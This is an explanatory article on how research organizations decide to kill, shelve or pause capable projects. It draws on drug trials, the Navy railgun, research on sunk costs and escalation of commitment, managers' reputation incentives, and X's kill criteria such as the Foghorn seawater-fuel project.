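# How research organizations decide to stop or shelve capable projects

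## What it means to kill, shelve or pause a project

Research organizations often stop projects before finishing them. Many of these projects have plainly failed. Others are capable, meaning that they work, or have a fair chance of working, when the organization stops them. The decision to stop a capable project is hard to make and hard to judge afterwards, because nobody finishes the work and finds out what it would have been worth.

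Killing a project means ending it with no plan to resume it. Pfizer killed danuglipron, a weight-loss pill, on April 14, 2025. The pill's latest dose studies had met their key objectives, and Pfizer said they had confirmed a dose that could be competitive in Phase 3, the large trials that precede approval. One of more than 1,400 participants had a possible drug-induced liver injury, which caused no symptoms and resolved after the person stopped taking the pill. After reviewing its data and recent advice from regulators, Pfizer stopped developing danuglipron but continued work on other obesity drugs.

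Shelving a project means stopping work but keeping the results so that someone could resume it. In 2021, after 16 years of work, the US Navy shelved its railgun, a weapon that launches solid projectiles by magnetic force. By 2017, a prototype on land had fired rounds at more than 4,500 miles per hour. According to Navy budget documents quoted in TWZ's *The Navy’s Railgun Looks Like It’s Finally Facing The Axe* (2021), the knowledge gained would be "documented and preserved" and the hardware kept for "potential future use". TWZ's *Railgun Being Fired By U.S. Navy Again After Abandoning It For Years* (2026) describes a three-day firing campaign in February 2025, and the US government now wants a railgun on its planned Trump-class battleships.

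Pausing a project means stopping it for a time, with a stated or implied condition for restarting. On September 6, 2020, a standard review process triggered a pause in every trial of Oxford's coronavirus vaccine so that an independent committee could examine the safety data. Oxford University's *Global clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccine resume* (2020) reports that trials restarted in Britain, Brazil, South Africa and Japan, and that the US regulator authorized a restart on October 23, nearly seven weeks after the pause began. The restart condition, meaning what someone must show before paused work may resume, was that each country's regulator judged the trial safe.

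Some projects are paused until someone makes a decision, and need no new evidence to resume. In May 2024 the US Air Force paused the contract award for its next fighter jet so that the next administration could choose whether to build it and with which company. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Next-Generation Air Dominance (NGAD) Fighter* (2025), Boeing received the contract in March 2025.

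Managers do not always distinguish between these terms. In *The Stage-Gate Model*, Robert Cooper describes the review method that he named in the 1980s and that many companies use for new products. Senior managers meet before each phase of a project and typically choose among "Go, Kill, Hold, or Recycle". "Hold" could mean either shelving or pausing. The difference matters to the people on the project because a pause tells them what would restart the work, or at least who will decide, while shelving tells them only that it might restart.

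### The forward-looking rule

Economists have a standard rule for deciding whether to go on. Multiply the chance of success by the value of success, and subtract the cost still to come. Continue only if the answer is larger than the value of the best other use of the same people and money. In symbols, continue if

p × V − C > A

where p is the chance of success, V the value of success, C the remaining cost, and A what the organization would gain, net of cost, from the best alternative.

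The rule leaves out money already spent, which is a sunk cost that no later decision can recover. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, says that sunk costs "should not affect decisions about what to do next" and that officials must leave them out of an appraisal. It adds that equipment and buildings the organization has already bought still have a cost if the project keeps using them, because the organization could sell them or use them for something else. They count under A at what they would sell for or produce now, regardless of their original price.

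Suppose an organization has spent $900 million on a project, and finishing it will cost another $300 million for a 20% chance of a result worth $1 billion. For simplicity, assume the alternatives would only break even, so A is zero. Continuing is then worth 0.2 × $1 billion − $300 million, an average loss of $100 million, so the organization should stop. If finishing would cost only another $100 million, continuing would bring an average gain of $100 million, and the organization should go on. The $900 million already spent doesn't affect either answer.

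A manager who wants to continue a project because it is nearly finished may have a good argument, provided "nearly finished" means that there is little left to spend, but the $900 million the organization has already spent is not a reason to continue. The two arguments are easy to confuse because a project that has absorbed a lot of money is often close to its end. Organizations also systematically put more into a course of action after the evidence has turned against it, which researchers call escalation of commitment.

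The rule relies on uncertain estimates. With $300 million left to spend, the project breaks even at a 30% chance of success, so a manager who puts the chance at 20% would stop it and one who puts it above 30% would continue. Two competent people could easily disagree by that much about a project nobody has tried before. The remaining cost is also a forecast, and it usually comes from the team that would like to continue. Cooper warns that the financial data in such models are often uncertain or biased, and advises managers to use a scoring method alongside a risk-adjusted valuation.

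A project is also worth less the longer its benefits take to arrive. HM Treasury discounts most future benefits by 3.5% a year for the first 30 years. At that rate, $1 billion arriving in five years is worth $842 million today. If the organization pays the last $100 million now and waits five years for the result, its average gain falls from $100 million to about $68 million.

Splitting up the remaining work makes a larger difference. The first calculation assumed that the organization must commit the whole $300 million or nothing. Suppose instead that a $50 million test would show for certain whether the project will work, and that the other $250 million is needed only if it passes. The organization now pays $50 million for a 20% chance at a net $750 million, which is an average gain of $100 million. The odds, the prize and the full cost of finishing are the same as in the first calculation,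 where continuing lost an average of $100 million. The result improves because the organization stops after the test four times out of five and keeps the $250 million. Cooper compares the process to poker, with the bets growing as the information improves. The gain exists only if the organization stops when the test goes badly. If it tends to find reasons to carry on, it again loses an average of $100 million.

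### Four grounds for stopping

An organization may stop a project because it fails, costs too much, is no longer wanted, or succeeds but is dangerous. The first three reasons fit easily into the rule, since failure lowers the chance of success, an overrun raises the remaining cost, and a fall in demand lowers the value of success. Real cases mix these reasons. For example, the Navy's railgun wore out its barrels and needed bulky power and cooling equipment, and TWZ suggested that the Navy's progress with hypersonic missiles, which could do some of the same jobs, may also have counted against it.

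Clinical trials provide the best count of how often projects are stopped for each reason. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, trained a language model to classify the reasons sponsors gave for stopping 28,561 trials early. The most common reason was low enrollment, at 37%. Negative results, such as a drug not working, accounted for 7.6%, and safety or side effects for 3.4%. Yerunkar, Carlisle and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov*, classified 367 terminated trials at German and Californian university hospitals by hand and found a similar pattern, with 66% ending for non-scientific reasons, chiefly slow recruitment, and 22% for scientific ones. Low enrollment is probably best understood as a cost problem, since a trial with enough time and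 money could usually find more patients. These figures count stopped trials, and a company can stop one trial of a drug but keep developing the drug.

Most projects stopped for safety are failures rather than dangerous successes. A medicine that injures the people who take it has failed as a medicine, and regulators will probably refuse it and doctors will avoid it, so it loses commercial value too. A project is dangerous in the fourth sense when it does what its makers wanted and that ability is itself the hazard. One example is a laboratory that sets out to make a virus spread more easily and succeeds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the AI company as being in the same position in August 2026, when it paused some training partly because an upcoming model might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattack.

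The rule, as a company would normally apply it, gives the wrong answer in these cases. The chance of success is high, little may remain to spend, and the result is valuable to whoever owns it. The harm falls largely on other people, so the calculation leaves it out. A government appraisal that followed HM Treasury's method would include it, because that method counts costs to households, businesses and other bodies as well as to the organization proposing the project. A company has to add it deliberately, and then estimate the size of a harm that may never have happened before.

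Dangerous projects differ from ordinary ones in two further ways that limit what we can learn from ordinary cases. Bad news about an ordinary project weakens the case for continuing in a way everyone can see, whereas the finding that should stop a dangerous project also shows that the work is going well, so the people with the most reason to celebrate are the ones who have to stop. Shelving is a sensible, thrifty choice for a railgun, but it may leave much of the danger in place when the project is hazardous, because careful records of how to make a hazardous thing are themselves hazardous.

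Evidence about people and procedures does carry over. Teams grow attached to their work whatever it is, and executives dislike reversing themselves in public. A limit that managers waive whenever it becomes inconvenient will not restrain a dangerous project any better than an expensive one. Evidence from failed drugs and late weapons can therefore show how well stopping rules work under pressure. It is much less useful for learning how to recognize danger or what to do when a rival is close behind.

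### What makes a stop credible

A decision to stop a project is credible if people expect it to be carried out when its condition is met, if the stated reason is the real one, and if the decision holds.

Expectations matter because people act on them long before any decision. A team that believes missing a target will end the project has reason to test the riskiest part first and tell its managers early when something goes wrong, but if it believes someone will find more money, it can put off the bad news. The railgun program shows how the expectation of cancellation can weaken. Reports that the Navy was about to cancel it had circulated for years while funding stayed fairly steady, and in the program's last budget year Congress added $20 million that the Navy had not requested. Even after the Navy requested no funding, TWZ pointed out that Congress could still put money back. The vaccine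 pause followed a standard review process, so nobody had to argue from scratch during a pandemic that stopping was permissible.

It is difficult to check from outside whether the stated reason for stopping a trial is the real one, but Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a way to do it across thousands of trials. They looked at whether genetic evidence linked each drug's target to the disease. Trials that stopped for negative results had about 39% lower odds of having this support, as one would expect of drugs that did not work. Trials that stopped for poor enrollment or business reasons also had less of it, even though a shortage of volunteers should have nothing to do with genetics. Trials that stopped because of the Covid-19 pandemic, an external cause, showed no such pattern. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues conclude that some sponsors had lost confidence in the drug, whatever reason they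 reported. Another possible explanation is that doctors were reluctant to send patients to trials of unpromising drugs, so recruitment really did fail. In either case, doubts about the drug contributed to the decision, and "insufficient enrollment" omits them.

Sometimes the hidden reason is commercial. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) found that drug companies that bought smaller firms were less likely to develop an acquired project if it overlapped with their own products. By the paper's conservative estimate, 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were made to end the project and prevent future competition. A stated reason can also be accurate but uninformative. The European Medicines Agency's *Notification of discontinuation of a paediatric development* is a form on which a company explains why it has given up a drug that it had agreed to study in children,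 with separate entries for efficacy, safety, commercial and manufacturing reasons. For danuglipron, Pfizer filled in "other reason" with a sentence from its press release about "the totality of information". A reader cannot tell from this how much the one liver case influenced the decision, or what would have had to be different for Pfizer to continue developing the pill.

A stop holds only if nobody quietly undoes it. A killed project should never resume, and ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of trials, uses "terminated" only for a trial that will not. A pause holds if work restarts only once the restart condition is met, as it did for the Oxford vaccine. Shelving is harder to judge because shelved work is meant to be available for a possible return. The Navy's railgun, shelved in 2021, was fired again in February 2025, so anyone who had counted on the Navy being finished with railguns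 would have been mistaken. This does not show that the 2021 decision was insincere, since the firings were for an office that develops hypersonic technology and, as TWZ notes, may have had little to do with the gun as a weapon.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most organizations stop projects privately and don't publish their reasons. Innovation labs, drug firms and weapons programs are exceptions. Companies set up innovation labs to try ideas that mostly won't work out, so the labs routinely stop projects, and some have described how they do it. Drug firms work under disclosure rules. The United States has required sponsors to submit trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov since 2007, and the registry has a field, limited to 160 characters, for the reason a trial stopped. Weapons programs spend public money under named budget lines, so the public can see when a military service stops requesting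 funds for one.

All of these records are incomplete, especially for projects that ended early. In the German hospitals that Yerunkar and colleagues examined, 78% of completed trials had reported results, compared with 35% of terminated trials, and 14% of the terminated trials had no stated reason for stopping. The Navy restricted almost all public discussion of the railgun during the project's last years, and the Air Force classified its request for fighter proposals. Innovation labs have no registry, and much of what outsiders know about the labs' stopped projects comes from the labs themselves.

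## Why projects continue after the case for them has gone

Under the forward-looking rule, it shouldn't matter how much an organization has already spent on a project or who chose it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments in which both seem to matter. Economists have another explanation, in which managers know a project should end but keep it going to protect their reputations. Anyone designing a stop decision needs to know which explanation is right, because better information can help only if the manager is mistaken about the project.

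### Responsibility for a bad investment

Barry Staw, an organizational psychologist, published the founding experiment in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. He asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to make investment decisions for an imaginary company in decline. Some chose which of its two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would receive $10 million, and then saw figures for the next five years. The figures, assigned at random, showed either that the chosen division had recovered while the other got worse, or the reverse. These students then divided another $20 million between the divisions however they liked. The rest made only this second decision, and learned that another financial officer had made the first.

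Students who had chosen a division and watched it do badly gave it an average of $13.07 million of the new money. The other three groups gave the previously chosen division between $8.35 million and $9.43 million. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, meaning that investing more let the students keep believing their first choice had been sound.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the same materials and 400 people recruited online. The table shows the average amount, out of $20 million, that each group put into the division chosen first.

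| Who chose the division, and how it did | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The participant chose; it did badly | $13.07 million | $8.41 million |
| The participant chose; it did well | $9.18 million | $11.49 million |
| Someone else chose; it did badly | $9.43 million | $6.99 million |
| Someone else chose; it did well | $8.35 million | $9.02 million |

People in the new experiment also favored their own choices, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but they no longer rewarded failure. Those who had picked a losing division gave it less than half of the money. People gave a division $1.4 million more when they had chosen it themselves if it had done badly, and $2.5 million more if it had done well, so the extra money can't be purely an attempt to justify a mistake. A simpler explanation is that people who chose a division had picked the one they thought better, while many of those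 who inherited a choice would have picked the other. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* lists this kind of preference among the known causes of escalation, along with responsibility and a greater willingness to take risks when facing losses.

Other attempts have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave a Polish translation to 365 people and found no effect of responsibility. Their participants put more money into whichever division was doing better. But they had dropped a step in which Staw's students justified their first choice in writing, and writing a defense of a decision may help commit people to it. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which Staw had found escalation, but their participants either cut the failing division's share or split the money about evenly. By contrast, *Psychological antecedents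 of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, though neither was necessary.

There is moderate evidence that people favor projects they chose themselves, but the evidence that bad results make them invest more is poor. Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies in which people spent imaginary money. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the methods of experimental economics instead. They found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had made the investment themselves. Responsibility may matter more when people can lose real money.

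### Money already spent

Staw had varied who made the original decision, while *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) varied how much had been spent. In the paper's best-known question, students imagined running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor brought out a plane that was also invisible to radar, faster and much cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the money. Another 60 students read that an employee had suggested spending $1 million to develop such a plane from scratch, with the competitor's plane already on the market, and only 10 agreed.

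The two situations differ in more than past spending. The first group could finish a $10 million plane for $1 million, whereas the second group would get a $1 million plane, which might well be worse. Arkes and Blumer saw this problem and reran the second version with a $10 million plane. Again 10 of 60 students agreed, but they would now have had to spend ten times as much as the first group. Neither comparison keeps both the remaining cost and the quality of the plane the same, so some of the gap may come from ordinary reasoning about the future costs and benefits of finishing a nearly complete project.

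Past spending can enter the forward-looking rule, which is supposed to exclude it, by raising p, the estimated chance of success. In answer to a follow-up question, students who read that the company had already invested put the finished plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, against 34% among those who read that it had not. A seven-point difference is enough to reverse a close decision. It could raise a manager's estimate from 25% to 32%, past the 30% at which the earlier $1 billion project broke even, and the manager would continue the project while sincerely believing that past spending had not affected the decision.

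Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real purchases, in which people who asked to buy a season ticket to a university theater were randomly assigned to pay the full $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, buyers who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, while the two discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The final sample had only 54 people, so even the earlier difference is fragile. It would not have met the usual threshold for statistical significance if the test had also counted differences in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

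One explanation for these results comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. Each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so someone who is already well behind will risk a little more for a chance to get even. Arkes and Blumer add a second explanation, that people hate to look wasteful even when nothing is at stake. They asked students to imagine having cooked two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5, with room to eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one. When students chose between two ski trips they had already paid for, about a third of those taking economics picked the more expensive trip over the one they expected to enjoy more, the same share as among students who had never studied economics.

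Later work supports a sunk-cost effect but suggests it is smaller and less regular than answers to the airplane question imply. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled 98 measurements published between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence of the effect. They separate decisions about using something already paid for, like a theater ticket, from decisions about putting more money into an unfinished project. In the first kind, the effect fades with time, as it did at the theater. It is also stronger among students and young people, who supply much of the evidence, so experiments on undergraduates probably overstate it for experienced managers. Pooling published studies may also inflate the effect if researchers who found nothing were less likely to publish.

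Experiments in which people spend real money or effort have had mixed results. In one field experiment described by Roth and colleagues, households in Zambia that had paid more for a water purifier didn't use it more. In another, diners who had paid full price for a pizza buffet ate more than those who had paid half. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a better one for free. Most swapped, but 23% kept the worse ticket. About a third of that effect came from people's tendency to value what they already own.

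Sunk cost explains only part of the persistence that researchers have studied. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, used meta-analysis to compare the many causes proposed in more than 35 years of research. Berente, Salge and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Project Escalation*, reviewed 15 published cases of large information-systems projects that continued while failing. They trace the persistence to the organization around the project, where decision-makers could draw on several accepted kinds of justification and used different ones at different stages. On this account, a failing project can continue even if nobody misjudges a sunk cost.

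### What stopping reveals about a manager

Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut set out the economists' explanation in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (1989). A manager chooses a project partly on private judgment, which the company's owners cannot observe directly. The manager usually finds out before the owners whether the project is bad, and stopping a bad project would reveal the problem to them. Because skilled managers choose bad projects less often than unskilled managers do, the owners would then think less of the manager's judgment, and pay or promote accordingly. By carrying on, the manager keeps the bad news private for longer.

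A small example shows how strong this motive can be. Suppose half of all managers are skilled, and 20% of the projects skilled managers choose are bad, compared with 60% for unskilled managers. The owners start with a 50% estimate that their manager is skilled. If the manager stops the project, they conclude that it was bad. Unskilled managers choose three bad projects for every one that skilled managers choose, so the owners' estimate falls to 25%. If all managers carry on regardless of what they learn, carrying on reveals nothing and the estimate stays at 50%.

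Suppose the fall from 50% to 25% would cost the manager $500,000 in future pay. Continuing the project will lose the company $10 million on average, and the manager, as a shareholder, will lose 1% of that, or $100,000. The manager is therefore $400,000 better off continuing. This decision doesn't come from a miscalculation or the sunk-cost fallacy, so teaching the manager about sunk costs wouldn't change it.

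Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole extend the idea over a career in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996). In their model, managers want to be known for learning quickly. New managers overreact to early information because someone with very good information would act boldly on it. Later, a sharp change of course would imply that their early information was poor, so they start to underreact to news. Under this model, the person who launched a project with the most confidence may later be the slowest to abandon it.

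Continuing a bad project usually only delays its failure. The manager can still benefit from the delay if the project might recover, if they might have changed jobs by the time it fails, or if the failure could be blamed on something else. All three are possible in a research project that lasts a decade. The model also explains why managers like neutral reasons for stopping. A drug company that blames a shortage of volunteers, for example, can stop a trial without admitting that it picked the wrong drug.

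Public promises make stopping a project more damaging to a manager's reputation. Suppose that skilled and unskilled managers make promises equally often. Skilled managers promise success only when they have very good grounds, so just 5% of their promised projects are bad. Unskilled managers promise carelessly, and 60% of theirs are still bad. Stopping a promised project then cuts the chance that the manager is skilled from 50% to about 8%, instead of 25%. The drop is larger because the manager had publicly expressed confidence in the project.

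Prestige makes a project harder to stop mainly because more people are watching. When investors, newspapers and future employers all follow a project, the same loss of reputation does its manager more harm. But a distinguished record gives some protection. In the first example, if the owners had thought the manager 90% likely to be skilled, stopping would have lowered their estimate only to 75%. The manager with the most to lose by stopping is probably one who runs a famous project but has not yet built a reputation.

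Governments also have to answer to others when they stop a project. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, ran far over its early cost estimates, and Roth and colleagues cite it as an example of continuing a project to avoid wasting money already spent. But Britain and France had agreed to build it in a 1962 treaty with no withdrawal clause, so stopping would have meant breaking a public promise to an ally as well as writing off the money.

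Politicians may also use sunk costs as an argument without being misled by them. In 1981 Senator Denton told Congress that ending the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway project after $1.1 billion had been spent would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer concede that the waterway's supporters may have had other motives, but point out that the supporters chose this argument as the one most likely to persuade. The same article quotes a nuclear industry executive who planned to start building new plants before opponents noticed, on the theory that nobody would stop the work once the concrete had been poured.

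A public commitment can also help end a project if it concerns when to stop. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* counts publicly stated limits and stopping points among the pressures to abandon a failing project. A manager who ignores an announced limit loses face, so concern for reputation can help to end a project as well as prolong one.

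### Drug candidates and bad loans

In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein looked for this behavior among firms developing 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature firms with early-stage firms, which were smaller and had not yet brought a drug to market. The early-stage firms were more likely to move a candidate from Phase I, which mainly tests safety and dose, to Phase II, which tests for signs that the drug works. But their Phase II results were much less promising, and their candidates were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval.

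The small firms dropped fewer of their drugs after Phase I than large firms did, which suggests they applied a lower standard. If they had only had worse drugs and judged them by the same standard, they should have dropped more. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with only one viable drug are reluctant to give it up because the company may fail and they may lose their jobs. A large firm like Pfizer can drop a candidate and move the staff to another one.

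Continuing with worse odds is justified when A, the value of the best alternative, is low. A firm with one drug has no other drug to spend its money on, but it could return its cash to shareholders, so A need not be low. Guedj and Scharfstein found the pattern was stronger in early-stage firms with large cash reserves, which had the most to return and whose managers could continue without first persuading new investors. This supports their reading but doesn't prove it, because firms short of cash might have had to drop some candidates that deserved a trial, which would make the richer firms look lax by comparison. The way project teams work inside drug companies may also contribute.

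Staw returned to the subject with Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), this time with data from real companies. A bank that expects a borrower to default should set money aside for the loss, and eventually write the loan off. Either step amounts to admitting that the loan was a mistake. If the people who made the loans put off that admission, the bank is likely to make it sooner once they leave. In nine years of records from 132 California banks, turnover among senior managers predicted both larger provisions for loan losses and more write-offs.

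The result fits self-justification, because new managers have no mistake of their own to defend. It fits the reputation models just as well, since a write-off in a new manager's first year reflects on a predecessor's judgment. New managers also have a motive to recognize every possible loss at once, so that they can blame their predecessors and look better in later years. The old managers may therefore have acknowledged losses too slowly, the new ones too quickly, or both. The study does show that the decision to acknowledge a loss depended on who made it, and not only on the loans.

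### When persistence is reasonable

Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon defend many of these decisions to continue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010). They accept that money already spent has no value in itself, but argue that past spending often changes things that should affect the decision, such as the odds of success, the remaining options or other people's expectations.

Past effort may indicate how close a project is to success. Suppose engineers know that a fault lies in one of ten components and test them one at a time. The first test has a 10% chance of finding it. After eight tests have found nothing, the next has a 50% chance, so the eight failures are a good reason to continue. Now suppose a laboratory is trying a new method that has a 50% chance of being sound, and that a sound method succeeds in 20% of attempts. The first attempt also has a 10% chance of success. After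 eight failures, however, the method is probably unsound, and the next attempt has only about a 3% chance. Both teams can truthfully say that they have worked hard and might succeed soon, but only the engineers are closer to success, because each failed test ruled out a component.

Spending also reduces an organization's alternatives. An organization that began with $1.2 billion and has spent $900 million can no longer afford a different project that costs $1 billion, even if that project would have been the better choice at the start. It should compare the old project with what it can do with the remaining $300 million. If it carries on with a project it would not choose today, it is applying the forward-looking rule with a lower value of A, though an observer might call this a fallacy.

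A reputation for finishing projects can also be valuable to the organization. Suppliers are more willing to build specialized equipment, and partners to commit staff, for a customer that rarely cancels, so continuing one poor project might protect many better ones. Here the organization may benefit, unlike in the earlier example, where the manager gained $400,000 while the company lost $10 million. But the argument is easy to abuse, because almost any manager can claim to be protecting the organization's reputation.

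### Telling bias from good reasons

One project's failure rarely shows that continuing it was a mistake. People remember projects that continued and failed, but attribute the success of others that continued to determination. Staw raised this problem himself in a 1981 article, *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*. According to Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti's summary, he asked whether commitment really leads people into error, or whether "escalation" is just a label for decisions that turned out badly.

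An organization can check whether managers are too optimistic by recording the chance of success they give each time they decide to continue a project, then comparing those estimates with the results across many projects. If projects given a 40% chance succeed about 40% of the time, the managers' optimism is justified, even if they look stubborn. If only 20% succeed, something is inflating the estimates. Asking someone with no stake in the project to make a forecast from the same evidence gives an earlier warning. The managers may know things that the file leaves out, but then their forecasts should prove more accurate than the outsider's.

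The weakest projects that survive are a better guide to whether an organization stops projects too late than the average project, because a few great successes can hide many projects that should have ended. Under the forward-looking rule, even projects that only just survive should, on average, repay their remaining cost and whatever the organization gave up to continue them. If they regularly lose money, the organization is stopping too late. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that people can also abandon a good course of action too early, and an organization that worries only about escalation may do this. One sign of stopping too early is that abandoned projects go on to succeed elsewhere.

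Comparing more and less visible decisions might show whether a manager who continues a project is honestly mistaken or protecting a reputation. Managers worried about what others think should stop more readily when few people would notice, or when a budget cut or a pandemic gives them a neutral excuse, while managers who can't admit the mistake to themselves should carry on even in private. A change of manager can't separate the two explanations, because both predict that the successor will stop sooner.

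Reasons for continuing are also more credible when they were given before the results. A manager who wrote at the start that the first eight tests would probably fail, and explained what each failure would rule out, has a much better case for a ninth than one who thought of the explanation after the eighth. This is partly why researchers have tested written stopping rules as a remedy for escalation.

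## Setting the test before the work begins: innovation labs and research funders

A kill criterion is a result or limit, written down in advance, that ends a project if it is met. To be usable, it needs something to measure, a limit, a date, and someone who will act on the result. Writing it early helps because the team hasn't yet spent much money or told many people that the project will work. Innovation labs may need such rules more than most organizations. Schmidt and Calantone's *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* reports that managers are more likely to continue a failing project when the product is more innovative.

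X, a lab owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has written about its rules at length. It began in 2010 as Google X and produced the self-driving car company Waymo. Its head, Astro Teller (2016), gives the fullest account of its method in *The Moonshot Factory Operating Manual*.

### How X filters ideas

An idea qualifies if it addresses a problem affecting millions of people, uses a technology that sounds like science fiction, and has some chance of working within five to ten years. It then goes through three stages, each longer and more expensive than the last.

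| Stage | Time and resources | What the team tries to learn | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investigation | A few weeks and a few thousand dollars | What the biggest risks are | Dozens of ideas end |
| Extended investigation | A few months, a couple of people, a bit more money | Whether the hardest parts work in a prototype, and whether the product could pay | A handful of ideas survive |
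| Foundry | About a year, usually with fewer than ten people | Whether the idea could become a product and a business | About half of the projects end |

Survivors of the Foundry get a general manager and become full projects. X may also send an idea back to the start for rethinking.

In his Stanford eCorner talk *Shooting Down Moonshots* (2016), Teller said that the first team's explicit job is to find out as fast as possible why an idea is bad. If someone proposes collecting the energy of avalanches, for example, colleagues should first praise the idea's originality and then ask how to show that it won't work. The proposer earns credit for both the idea and the refutation. Teller said that about one idea in a hundred amounts to a perpetual motion machine. In the Foundry, most questions are no longer technical. Staff ask about regulation, market size, and whether the world would get the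 same benefit without X.

X deliberately keeps budgets small. In DLD's *Radical Innovation*, a 2025 interview for a Munich technology conference, Teller said a team may get $10,000 or $30,000 to reach the next level, for an idea with perhaps a 1% chance of success. At $30,000 each, a hundred ideas cost $3 million to check, which is cheap if one of them becomes a large business. But an idea that needs $300,000 for a fair test may end for lack of money, and X would never learn whether it was good.

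### Starting with the part most likely to fail

X tells its teams to work on the riskiest part of a project first. Teller illustrates this with a project to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. Building the pedestal first looks like progress, but nobody doubted that it could be built.

Starting with the hard part of a project can save a lot of money. Suppose a product is worthless unless both of its parts work. The easy part costs $8 million and has a 90% chance of working, while the hard part costs $2 million and has a 10% chance. A team that starts with the easy part spends $8 million and then, nine times out of ten, another $2 million, for an average of $9.8 million. A team that starts with the hard part spends $2 million and then, one time in ten, another $8 million, for an average of $2.8 million. The chance that both parts work is 9% either way.

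The hardest part isn't always the right place to start, however, because testing it may be very expensive. If a test costs c and the project has a chance p of passing it, and the tests are independent, the cheapest order starts with the lowest value of

c ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose a $100,000 market study has a 20% chance of ending a project, and a $10 million prototype has an 80% chance. Dividing each test's cost by its chance of ending the project gives $500,000 for the study and $12.5 million for the prototype. The study has the lower figure, so it should come first, even though the prototype is more likely to end the project. This is a good reason to estimate costs and demand while the prototype is still crude, as X does.

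X applies the same thinking when it funds full projects. Teller writes that X turns the biggest risks into milestones, and a team that removes one may receive more money or permission to grow. He says X doesn't simply give more to teams that show progress, because a team can always make progress on something easy. Loon, which aimed to provide internet access from high-altitude balloons, first had to keep a balloon up for three months. One of its next milestones was to lower the balloons' total cost. By April 2016 the balloons were carrying phone calls, and Teller told his Stanford audience that X knew Loon was possible, but the project later closed anyway. Rives (2022), in *Moonshot Compost*, describes how Loon's laser links became a later X project, Taara.

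### Foghorn and the price of gasoline

Foghorn shows how a kill criterion works when a team can put a number on it. The project set out to make carbon-neutral fuel by extracting carbon dioxide and hydrogen from seawater and combining them. It began after someone at X read a paper on the subject in the summer of 2013. In *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel*, project leader Kathy Hannun (2016) explains how the team chose its limit. Drivers in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia, were then paying about $8 for a gallon of gasoline. Marketing, distribution and profit would take about $3, leaving $5 for production. The team agreed to stop if it couldn't see a way to make the fuel for $5 per gallon of gasoline equivalent (the amount with the same energy as a gallon of gasoline) within five years.

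This was a good criterion. The team worked it out from market prices, which it couldn't adjust to suit its results. It was also generous, since fuel that could compete only in Scandinavia would still have passed, and anyone outside the project could understand it.

Comparing the project with the limit was much harder, because nobody had built a full-scale plant. Hannun says half of the team's work went into modeling costs. The team took its figures for extracting carbon dioxide from experiments on the prototype, and its figures for hydrogen from people in the hydrogen industry. A chemical engineer who had built cost models for oil refineries added expenses the others might have missed, including maintenance, labor, taxes and overhead. The process did make fuel, but the team estimated that it would cost $8 to $16 a gallon. Even the lowest estimate was 60% over the limit.

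Smithsonian Magazine's *Fuel from Seawater?* reports a more encouraging estimate from US Navy researchers, who were also making fuel from seawater. They expected it to cost $3 to $6 a gallon, and most of that range would have met Foghorn's $5 limit. A team that badly wanted to continue could have kept the limit and used the Navy's estimate, so the refinery engineer probably did as much to stop the project as the limit did.

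Hannun found it harder than she had expected to recognize when the project should end. The team kept asking whether a breakthrough might be close, and she struggled to decide when a flaw was fatal. Because a breakthrough was always possible, she had to judge whether it was likely enough to justify continuing. She ended the project after two years of full-time work.

Her second reason is that cheap sea fuel needed more basic research on extracting carbon dioxide and producing renewable hydrogen, and X was a poor place to do it when other projects could have an effect within ten years. In the forward-looking rule, this means that A, the value of the best alternative, was high. Foghorn was a fairly easy test of the method because both reasons favored stopping and the estimate was so far over the limit. We can't tell from this case what X would have done with an estimate of $5.50.

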